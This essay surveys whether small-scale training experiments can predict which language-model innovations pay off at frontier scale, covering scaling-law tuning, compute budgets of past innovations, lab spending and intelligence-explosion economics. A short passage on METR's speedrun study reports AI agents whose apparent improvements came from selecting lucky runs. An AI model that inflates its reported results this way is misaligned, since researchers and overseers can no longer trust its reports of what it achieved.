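Their data also contain a possible scale-dependent innovation, lowering the learning rate during training, which helped more as compute grew and seemed to steepen the loss curve. The trend was visible below 3×10^19 FLOP, but they measured it before tuning the batch size, so part of it could be an artefact.

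### Hundreds of attempts at each size

Many researchers have concluded from such problems that models below about 100 million parameters are too small for reliable scaling laws. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models are usable and that the problems come from how they are tuned.

They trained Transformers of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on 32 tokens per parameter. The main runs used about 3×10^15 to 1.4×10^19 FLOP by the 6ND rule. For each size they drew random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights during training). They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They fitted the law to models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on the larger ones.

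To see how much tuning the law requires, they repeated the fit using the best of fewer configurations at each size. With 4 configurations, no scaling law was visible. With 16, bad configurations still added too much noise for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need many attempts because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four attempts therefore have about a 28 per cent chance of finding one at the smaller size and a 73 per cent chance at the larger. A search with so few attempts will usually overstate loss more for small models than for large ones, which makes the curve look too steep.

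Lourie and colleagues also estimate an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss. γ falls towards 1 as models grow. If random variation between runs is negligible, the expected gap between the best of M attempts and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). In their example, 100 attempts at γ = 2 come as close to the optimum as 14 at γ = 1 or about 860 at γ = 3.

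The figure of 256 depends on how widely they searched. Their learning rates spanned a factor of 10,000, and someone who starts from good published settings for a familiar design would need fewer attempts. But a new design has no such settings, so a comparison can easily favour the old one.

Other refinements made the law more precise but did not determine whether it was visible. Tuning separately for each amount of training text halved the squared error on the largest model, and learning-rate decay cut it by 98 per cent. Changing how parameters were counted made little difference, which seems to conflict with Pearce and Song. Both findings can hold, because a law fitted and tested with the same count may predict losses well even if another count would give different exponents.

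With full tuning, the law predicted the loss of the 268-million-parameter model to within about 0.0045 bits per character. If a token averages four and a half characters, that is 0.014 nats per token, or around 1 per cent of the reducible loss that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives at this budget. An error of 2 per cent per measurement is therefore a realistic assumption for a well-tuned experiment, and perhaps slightly pessimistic.

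That prediction extends the fit eightfold in model size, or 64-fold in compute. Further out, the forecasts become unstable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scale because the estimated floor varied widely from sample to sample. Differences between two fitted laws far from the data therefore mostly reflect differences in their estimated floors.

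### A test on a question with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a design choice that took the field nearly three years to settle. The original Transformer normalised values after each block (post-norm), while later designs do so before each block (pre-norm). An influential 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plentiful data. In 2020 a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm gives better-behaved updates at the start of training, and pre-norm became standard.

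The test used three sizes. Post-norm received extra attempts because it was harder to tune.

| Parameters | Post-norm configurations | Pre-norm configurations | Runs that cost as much as one billion-parameter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 511 | 128 | 65,536 |
| 34 million | 512 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 64 |

Together, the runs use about 4.6 times as much compute as a single billion-parameter run, and the largest size accounts for 4 of that 4.6. The total is on the order of 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run.

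Pre-norm had lower loss and scaled better over the tested range. It was also easier to tune, and good configurations became much more common as models grew. Many post-norm runs stayed stuck at a worse loss even at the largest size.

The prediction for large models depends on whether the two designs are assumed to share a floor. With a shared floor, pre-norm stays ahead and its advantage grows with compute. With separate floors, the fitted post-norm curve eventually overtakes the pre-norm curve, but only beyond the tested sizes. Both versions predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so those results can't be used to tell which version gives the right answer. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm by also considering ease of tuning and giving more weight to the curves near the data.

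That is a sensible judgement, but they knew beforehand which design had won. The experiment shows that the compute for a few runs of billion-parameter models is enough to identify the better design in the setting tested. It is weaker evidence that a team without hindsight would have forecast the frontier correctly. A blind test of a design whose large-scale result is not yet known would be more convincing.

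### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Searching hundreds of configurations is practical only for small models, so teams need another way to choose settings for larger ones. Yang, Hu and others proposed one approach, maximal update parametrization, in 2021. It adjusts the initial weights and learning rates of different layers according to the network's width, so that updates have a comparable effect at every width. The best learning rate for a narrow network should then be close to the best for a wide one.

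Another approach is to measure how the best settings change with model size and extrapolate. Porian and colleagues searched learning rates and batch sizes on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted a power law to each, and used those laws to choose the settings for larger models. The search used 2.0×10^20 FLOP, more than the 1.5×10^20 needed for one complete scaling experiment. They estimate in hindsight that models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, with about a fourteenth of the compute.

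Either approach makes it easier to measure an exponent, because the largest models no longer need a separate search for good settings. Larger models are also less sensitive to slightly wrong settings, according to Lourie and colleagues, who caution that this might change under maximal update parametrization. But a new optimizer or architecture may need a different transfer rule, and using the old one could make the new method's advantage seem to shrink, as may have happened with Muon.

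### When the ranking reverses

The ranking of some choices does change as models grow, even when measured carefully. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how many times to repeat a scarce collection of 100 million tokens. The scarce text made up 80 per cent of each training run and general web text made up the rest, so more repetition also meant longer training.

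On a collection of mathematical text, 16 repetitions gave a lower loss than 8 for models with 50 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 8 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.104. At 520 million, the advantage of 8 grew to about 0.5 and appeared in all twelve paired comparisons across two independent experiments. Training with 8 repetitions also used half as much compute as training with 16.

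Suppose option B beats option A in a small model. The ranking reverses in a larger model if the increase in size lowers A's loss more than B's, and the difference exceeds B's original lead. For example, if B leads by 0.05 in the small model, and the larger model lowers A's loss by 0.30 and B's by 0.20, A will be ahead by 0.05. Repeating the small experiment would measure B's original lead more precisely but give no information about the 0.30 and the 0.20, so the team has to test several sizes.

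Wang and Kanamori used this idea to shortlist repetition counts. They measured seven counts at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extrapolated how much worse each was than the best, and kept three. For both medical and legal text, the shortlist included the best count at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from 80 million parameters would have raised the loss by 0.85 on medical text and 2.5 on legal text. By their estimate, the small runs plus three large ones would take about a third of the compute needed to test all seven counts at full size.

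Predicting a single winner was less reliable. A formula fitted to the 35- and 50-million-parameter models correctly predicted the best number of repetitions for the mathematical text at 80 million parameters, but predicted 4 instead of 8 at 520 million. The reversals are large because repetition lets bigger models memorise the text. Two architectures trained on fresh text would usually differ much less, so a reversal between them would be harder to notice and predict.

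### Changes of data and noisy benchmarks

Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to changes in the model. When the training data stay the same, models with equal loss have similar abilities, so a lower loss reliably indicates a better model. This does not hold when the training data differ, so researchers comparing datasets usually use benchmarks, where a small model's scores may be mostly noise.

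Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how often a small-scale comparison of datasets agrees with a larger one. They used models trained on 25 datasets and checked, for every pair of datasets, whether models with 60 million to 750 million parameters ranked the pair in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters.

For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between datasets by the noise, meaning the random variation in score between a model's last few checkpoints (copies saved during training). This ratio explained about 63 per cent of the variation between benchmarks in how often the small models ranked pairs of datasets correctly. Neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted this well. The noise can be substantial. On a set of difficult school science questions, a billion-parameter model's accuracy varied by 1.7 percentage points over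 its last 30 checkpoints.

Averaging results over several checkpoints improved the predictions. So did dropping noisy parts of a benchmark and replacing accuracy with a smoother measure based on the probability the model gave to the correct answer. These methods reduce random error, but they can't correct for a dataset whose advantage changes with scale, such as one filtered so heavily that too little text remains for a large run.

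Small models get no useful score on some benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues cite work showing that on certain tasks only models trained with a lot of compute score above chance. If every small model gets about 25 per cent on a test with four options per question, they are all guessing, and more repetitions will not produce a meaningful ranking. RL on a model that never solves a problem has the same difficulty. A team may be able to avoid this problem with a smoother measure or easier tasks, but it then has to assume that progress on the substitute predicts progress on the real task.

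### Which gaps are within reach

The table applies the five-scale calculation to gaps that researchers have reported between real methods, with the same 2 per cent error and the floor assumed to be known.

| Comparison | Gap in exponent | Growth of the multiplier per tenfold increase in compute | Standard errors over two orders of magnitude | Standard errors over four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.026 | 90% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
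| Example used above | 0.010 | 23% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Growing and standard Transformers (Chen and colleagues) | 0.0055 | 11% | 0.7 | 1.4 |

A small academic budget is enough to detect a gap as large as the one between the Transformer and the LSTM. Poor tuning could still bias the measured size of the gap, but only very poor tuning could create all of it. Small experiments can also usually rank methods near the sizes tested, if the methods are well tuned and the measure is not too noisy. The successful predictions by Lourie and colleagues, Porian and colleagues, and Wang and Kanamori all extended less than a hundredfold in compute, far short of the millionfold increase from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP.

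The growing networks are an example of the harder case. Chen and colleagues report small statistical errors, which imply a scatter of less than half a per cent around their curves. That is well below the 2 per cent assumed here, so uneven tuning is a bigger concern than random error. Over their hundredfold range of compute, a gap of 0.0055 between the exponents changes the ratio of the two reducible losses by only about 2.5 per cent. If worse tuning raised the standard Transformer's reducible loss by that much more at the top of the range than at the bottom, the whole gap would be an artefact, and more runs with the same settings would reproduce it.

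Small experiments are just as weak at showing that a method is scale-invariant. With five scales over two orders of magnitude, the 95 per cent interval on a difference between exponents is about ±0.015. Even if two curves look parallel, the multiplier could therefore be growing by 35 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. When researchers report that an optimizer or a network component leaves the slope unchanged, they have often ruled out only a large effect.

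## Where past innovations were found and how laboratories confirm new ones

Another way to judge whether small experiments are enough is to look at how much compute the inventors of past innovations used. If the most valuable methods took little, researchers may be able to find more with a fixed stock of chips. The record is open to dispute, partly because an idea can be proven at large scale years after its first demonstration, with a thousand or more times as much compute.

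### A claim that the largest advances needed large experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which correspond to scale-invariant innovations, and "compute-dependent" ones. Compute-dependent innovations help a lot at high compute but help little or do harm at low compute. The paper estimates the gain from seven innovations using published results, then tests five of them in GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

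Two of the five change attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from earlier ones. In sparse attention, each token uses only some of the earlier tokens. Attention has several "heads" that work in parallel, and in multi-query attention they all share one stored record of the earlier tokens instead of having one each.

| Innovation | Group | Gain estimated from the literature | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
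|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1, with 12 times faster decoding | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
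| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 1, with 2–4 times faster training | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods came closer to the baseline in the larger model, as the classification predicts. But the effects of the compute-independent methods also changed with scale, and their combined gain roughly halved. All the models trained for 50,000 steps, far short of the 600,000 that a full-size model of this kind needs to converge. Their sizes also differ only about twofold, which is too narrow a range to establish a trend.

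The figures for the larger model also contradict each other. Sanderson and colleagues define the multiplier so that it is at least 1 for any method that reaches the baseline's final loss within the 50,000 steps. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 versus 3.542), yet they report a multiplier of 0.96 for it.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) draws on this study, which he co-wrote, to argue that the largest past advances needed "large amounts of compute to develop and validate", and that this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve. He credits compute-dependent innovations with perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. In the study itself, Sanderson and colleagues are more cautious about discovery, saying that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments and that only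 the most substantial benefits require scale.

### What the inventors used

A long reply to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, posted with a copy of the article on the forum LessWrong, disputes the article's history. According to the reply, researchers first developed the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with about 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than current frontier runs use. It also argues that a method's benefit can grow with scale and still be predictable, and that the important question is whether small experiments can predict its value at large scale.

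The original papers mostly support the figure of 10^19.

| Innovation | Hardware and training time | Compute of a single run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base model | 8 P100 chips, 12 hours | 3.3×10^18 |
| Transformer, big model | 8 P100 chips, 3.5 days | 2.3×10^19 |
| Mixture of experts, language modelling | 16–32 K40 chips, 15–47 hours | 6×10^17 to 8×10^18 |
| Mixture of experts, translation | 64 K40 chips, 1–6 days | 2×10^19 to 1.2×10^20 |
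| Multi-query attention | One board with 8 TPUv2 cores | Plausibly about 10^19 |

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues tested the Transformer on translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Sanderson and colleagues took their estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain from these results, so a gain they class as compute-dependent was already visible in runs on eight chips. The estimate is too high as a comparison of architectures, because it compares the Transformer with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. Compared with the best earlier single models, the same results give a 5- or 6-fold gain, and the Transformer also translated better.

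*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) added a layer of experts to an LSTM. Its smallest-budget model slightly outperformed the best published LSTM after the same ten passes through the text. The model used about 6×10^17 FLOP and the LSTM about 7×10^18, calculated from the paper's chip counts, training times and measured speeds, which gives a multiplier of more than 11. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the compute of the longer translation runs by assuming that a K40 chip sustained 3.7 trillion operations per second. Shazeer and colleagues measured between 0.7 and 1.6 trillion in their language-modelling runs, so the table's translation figures may be several times too high.

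They also trained models with more and more experts on datasets of 10 billion and 100 billion words, keeping the arithmetic per word about the same. The additional experts helped more on the larger dataset. Each of the longer runs took roughly 10^19 FLOP, so this early sign that the benefit grows with scale did not require a large experiment either.

Multi-query attention, by contrast, is meant to make a trained model faster. A Transformer writes text one token at a time, and for each token it has to read the stored record of all earlier tokens from memory. Moving this data can take longer than the arithmetic. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) used multi-query attention to reduce the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds in a small translation model, though the model's predictions were slightly worse. A training step took about 0.43 seconds. At the board's peak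 speed of roughly 1.8×10^14 FLOP per second, 10^19 FLOP would amount to about 130,000 steps, so 10^19 FLOP is a plausible figure for training one model.

Sanderson and colleagues measured how multi-query attention affects training loss, which the method was not meant to improve. The memory it saves in a larger model is easy to calculate, as the reply on LessWrong points out, but its effect on quality is harder to calculate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that models with multi-query attention performed worse than the original Transformer at equal context length, and that later variants recovered most of the lost performance.

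The experiments were small by today's standards but less so by those of 2017. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the best earlier single model for English-to-French translation, Google's mixture of experts, had used 1.2×10^20 FLOP, only about five times as much as the big Transformer. The big Transformer was therefore arguably a near-frontier experiment for translation. A single modern chip could repeat it in less than a day, but a comparable discovery today might require more compute.

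These three innovations are also an unrepresentative sample, as the reply acknowledges. Very large gains are easy to notice, so researchers probably find the methods that produce them early and at small scale. Many smaller improvements may be harder to find and to extrapolate to larger scales. The three share an author, Noam Shazeer of Google, which suggests that a researcher's judgement matters as well as compute.

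Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is important for finding innovations. It points out that many of the most notable ones, including modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have a lot of compute. But these companies also attract the best-paid researchers, and Google's access to thousands of chips does not explain an experiment that used eight. DeepSeek, with much less compute, developed multi-head latent attention, a later variant of multi-query attention.

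### Thirty-six innovations and the compute behind them

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each family. Choosing innovations that developers had adopted avoids relying on a few famous examples. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The following distribution groups his estimates by size.

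| Compute of all experiments in the paper (FLOP) | Innovations | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | 25% |
| Up to 10^20 | 5 | 39% |
| 10^20 to 10^21 | 4 | 50% |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 6 | 67% |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 5 | 81% |
| Above 10^23 | 7 | 100% |

Barnett concludes that a cap on compute would not by itself slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Capping the experiments for each innovation at the training compute of GPT-2, roughly 2×10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the listed innovations. Restricting researchers to eight H100s, leading Nvidia processors from 2022, would have had a similar effect.

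The half of the innovations that would have survived includes many that can't change a scaling exponent. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. These 13 make the same calculation faster or spread it over more chips, and researchers can check them without training a full model. Among the other 23, only nine used less than 2×10^21 FLOP, and all nine date from 2023 or earlier. Of the eight innovations from 2024, seven used more than 6×10^22 FLOP.

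This recent increase may reflect larger validation experiments rather than ideas becoming harder to find, because some papers combine a first demonstration with large-scale validation and Barnett counts the compute for both. The first mixture-of-experts language models used less than 10^19 FLOP each, while the experiments for DeepSeekMoE, the version behind DeepSeek-V3, used 1.2×10^23 FLOP. The experiments for multi-head latent attention used 1.6×10^23 FLOP. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes mixture of experts as a prominent way for companies to build their largest models, nine years after the first small demonstration. Work in between included methods for balancing the load between experts and distributing them across many chips.

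Two of the ideas appear twice in Barnett's list, once for the original paper and once for DeepSeek's own tests. These entries give a rare indication of how much compute validation takes. DeepSeek used 8.6×10^22 FLOP to confirm a method that trains a model to fill in missing passages, and 1.7×10^23 FLOP to test predicting several tokens at once. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, or about 3.4×10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their usual 16-bit peak. At that rate, the tests of predicting several tokens would have used about 5 per cent as much compute as the final run.

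Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.86 to 3.38. If this trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need 10^24 FLOP, and a compute cap at that level could slow progress. But training budgets for notable models have grown faster, by 4.1-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. The experiments behind adopted innovations have therefore become smaller relative to those budgets, which counts against the idea that researchers must keep testing at a fixed fraction of frontier compute.

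Barnett's figures show how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed. They leave out failed experiments, earlier research that each paper built on, later validation by other teams, and closed laboratories' unpublished discoveries. These omissions make the totals too low. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, and Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. He also notes that they might turn to different kinds of innovation, favouring methods that small runs can confirm.

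### Muon and the speed contest

A method developed in a very small experiment can come into general use. Muon, the optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole, originated in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. According to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, developers have since adopted Muon widely, although the contest's models are far smaller than any frontier model.

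In March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. Eight H100 chips running at peak speed for that long would perform about 7×10^17 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Runs this short use so little compute that researchers can try many ideas and repeat each one until the average is reliable. The contest therefore suits methods like Muon, whose advantage over AdamW already appears in small models.

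Validating Muon took larger runs and more compute than discovering it, and the results were less consistent. The tests described earlier gave multipliers between 1.1 and 1.9, and researchers still disagree about whether the advantage shrinks as models grow. Developers could reasonably adopt Muon without settling this, because they only need the multiplier to exceed 1 at the size they intend to train.

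Other contest ideas may not help with large models. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes one that uses only the first 2,048 tokens of each training document, which makes the updates less erratic. Some web documents are up to 70,000 tokens long, and each update in the contest uses 262,144 tokens, so a single document could otherwise make up more than a quarter of an update. With updates of 16 million tokens, the same document would make up less than half a per cent, and the problem would largely disappear. Researchers can therefore predict without a large experiment that the gain should fade.

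### AI systems that search for training improvements

Researchers can also use the speedrun to test whether AI systems can find training improvements by themselves. In July 2026, METR reported six long runs in which AI agents, programs that write code and run experiments on their own, tried to improve on the contest's March 2026 record.

To compare agents and people by cost, METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to reduce the training time by 1 per cent. It then looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, which it calls the agent's expenditure horizon. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

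The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. METR estimates that $3,000 of human labour buys a gain of 1.2 per cent, or about one second. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs, so they had only been selecting lucky runs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the best models' contributions good enough to include. METR considers the gains modest compared with what people have spent on the contest, though agents could still help human researchers considerably.

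The measure of success was the training time of a very small model, so the results don't show whether the agents' changes would help a larger one. METR chose the speedrun partly because its results are cheap to check, and notes that the effect of a new pretraining method on a frontier model may not be clear until a developer has spent millions of dollars on training. Automated search is therefore likely to do best on innovations that work at small scale, and it could miss methods that help only in large runs.

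Compute for experiments made up 70–90 per cent of the cost of most of the agents' runs. METR says its set-up was wasteful and that better-organised agents would need fewer experiments, so this high share may not mean that compute limits automated research even at the smallest scale. METR also mentions AlphaEvolve and other systems that have improved algorithms on difficult problems, but warns that the typical return from such searches is hard to judge because researchers mostly publish successes.

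### Ladders of test runs

Laboratories usually test a new method at several scales, starting small and increasing the compute only if the results remain good. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas and a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP. If it tests every idea with 10^21 FLOP, then repeatedly keeps the best tenth and gives each remaining idea ten times as much compute, each round takes 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the compute for a frontier run.

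| Ideas tested | Compute for each (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| 100 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

The whole search takes 4×10^24 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the frontier run. Testing all 1,000 ideas with 10^24 FLOP each would take as much compute as ten frontier runs.

A method whose advantage fades with scale passes the first test on such a ladder and fails a later one, so the laboratory wastes some compute but discovers the problem. If a method starts poorly and improves with scale, it may never reach the second test. For example, the method in the first section whose multiplier starts at 0.5 would fail at 10^21 FLOP, where its multiplier is 0.94, unless the laboratory also looked at the trend across smaller scales. Sanderson and colleagues advise researchers not to dismiss an idea on small-scale results alone if they have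 reason to think its benefits depend on compute.

Small runs can predict the performance of much larger ones when the method is settled. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments with a thousandth of its compute, a longer extrapolation than any in the previous section. However, OpenAI was predicting the result of a single recipe. Choosing between two similar methods requires more accuracy, because a small error that hardly matters in such a forecast can reverse the comparison.

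Another commenter asked whether the same approach had failed for GPT-4.5, which they considered a failure. Someone replied with a rumour that the model's loss had been good but that it had performed poorly on real tasks. If the rumour is true, the scaling law for loss held, but loss no longer predicted usefulness. Neither commenter offered evidence.

### How much research compute goes to final runs

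Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the division for three of them. The OpenAI estimate came from earlier work by Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

Denain and Wu estimated what each Chinese company's released models would have cost to train by dividing the training compute by the chips' likely speed and multiplying by a rental price. They matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

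| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs | Other spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and Denain and Wu estimate that the model cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent.

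The remaining money pays for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never release, as well as the search for better methods, so it does not follow that finding them takes three to nine times as much compute as using them. Chips also sit idle more often during research, while people wait for results or fix errors, so research accounts for a smaller share of actual operations than of spending.

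The totals don't indicate the size of individual experiments, either. OpenAI could have spent the $4.5 billion on a handful of near-frontier runs or on many thousands of small ones. Only the first would support the claim that innovation depends on large experiments. The total does suggest that the companies value additional experiments highly, because they could have used the same chips for longer final runs or for serving customers. According to Epoch AI, one reason experiments need so much compute is to test whether algorithms scale.

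A company that follows others can learn from them what works, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a faster case of imitation, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Knowing that a method works at full size removes much of the need to test alternatives, but developers at the frontier do not have that knowledge yet.

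### What researchers report

The most direct accounts of laboratory practice come from people who have worked in the laboratories. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each one to imagine that the company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its recent rate.

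Most of the five said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They guessed that progress in this scenario would be 2 to 20 times as fast, far less than the 900-fold increase in labour, and stressed how uncertain they were.

They also described small experiments as standard practice. Writing the code for a small experiment often takes longer than running it, so AI programmers could let teams run many more of them. Teams usually find errors in small runs before they start large ones, so better programming would save less time at large scale. One researcher cautioned that more small experiments would have limited value if their results didn't hold at larger scale. The researcher's example was generative adversarial networks, an older method for producing images, which can fail at small scale and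 succeed with more compute. A team could partly avoid this problem by choosing the smallest scale that still gives useful information.

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a similar account in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that researchers who only look for efficiency gains in small runs may end up with methods that don't scale. A laboratory therefore also has to keep training large models, partly because they provide information it can't get any other way. He guessed that with ten times the compute, the Gemini programme would progress about five times as fast. Alex Paino of OpenAI described the same risk when he said that many promising innovations disappoint in large runs.

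These accounts agree that small tests are routine and not fully reliable, but none of the researchers said what proportion of promising ideas fail at scale or how large a run had to be before the failure became clear. A disappointment could be a method that lost half its advantage or one that became harmful.

The sample is also small and selective. Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts, and believes they mostly represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so they may not describe current work on reinforcement learning well. All five worked at companies with a lot of compute, where researchers routinely run large tests to resolve doubts. Researchers with fewer chips might have relied on more careful small experiments.

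Josephson also points out that what researchers at a leading laboratory call a "small" experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed perform 10^19 FLOP in about four minutes. When these researchers say that an idea failed to scale up from small runs, those runs may have used far more compute than the first Transformer.

Researchers can also report only the failures they have seen. They remember ideas that passed the early tests and then disappointed, because those failures were expensive. If a laboratory rejected a method after small-scale tests and it would have become valuable later, nobody there would know unless another laboratory succeeded with it. Researchers' accounts of ideas that fail at scale are therefore little evidence of how many good ideas the early tests have wrongly eliminated.

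## What forecasts assume about experiments and fixed compute

If AI systems could do everything that human AI researchers do, but the world's stock of chips stopped growing, software progress might speed up, because each improvement would let the same chips run more of these systems, or better ones. Progress might instead stall, because new ideas get harder to find or because the systems have too little compute to test and use them. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion differ largely because they assume different things about how heavily research depends on compute.

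### More researchers against harder ideas

Most of these forecasts start from an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. When φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as A rises. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

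If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If nothing else limits research, F grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). Progress accelerates if φ + λ > 1. Forecasters usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 7 per cent. If λ is instead 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7 per cent.

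In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from such evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives their range for r as 1 to 4 and lists others' central estimates, which run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

This argument counts only researchers as research effort. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the strongest objections is that progress also needs compute-intensive experiments, so adding researchers might not speed it up beyond some point.

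### How easily researchers can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The standard formula for research effort with compute K and labour L is

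F = [γ·K^s + (1 − γ)·L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute. With γ = 0.5 and K and L both starting at 1, the table shows how much research effort rises when AI multiplies labour while compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
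| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any σ below 1 limits research effort, but the limit can be very high. At σ = 0.9, progress could accelerate for a long time before the shortage of compute stopped it, while at σ = 0.5, ten times the labour brings most of the possible gain.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when growth becomes explosive at fixed compute. If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts, and the condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1, which would mean that progress accelerates even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

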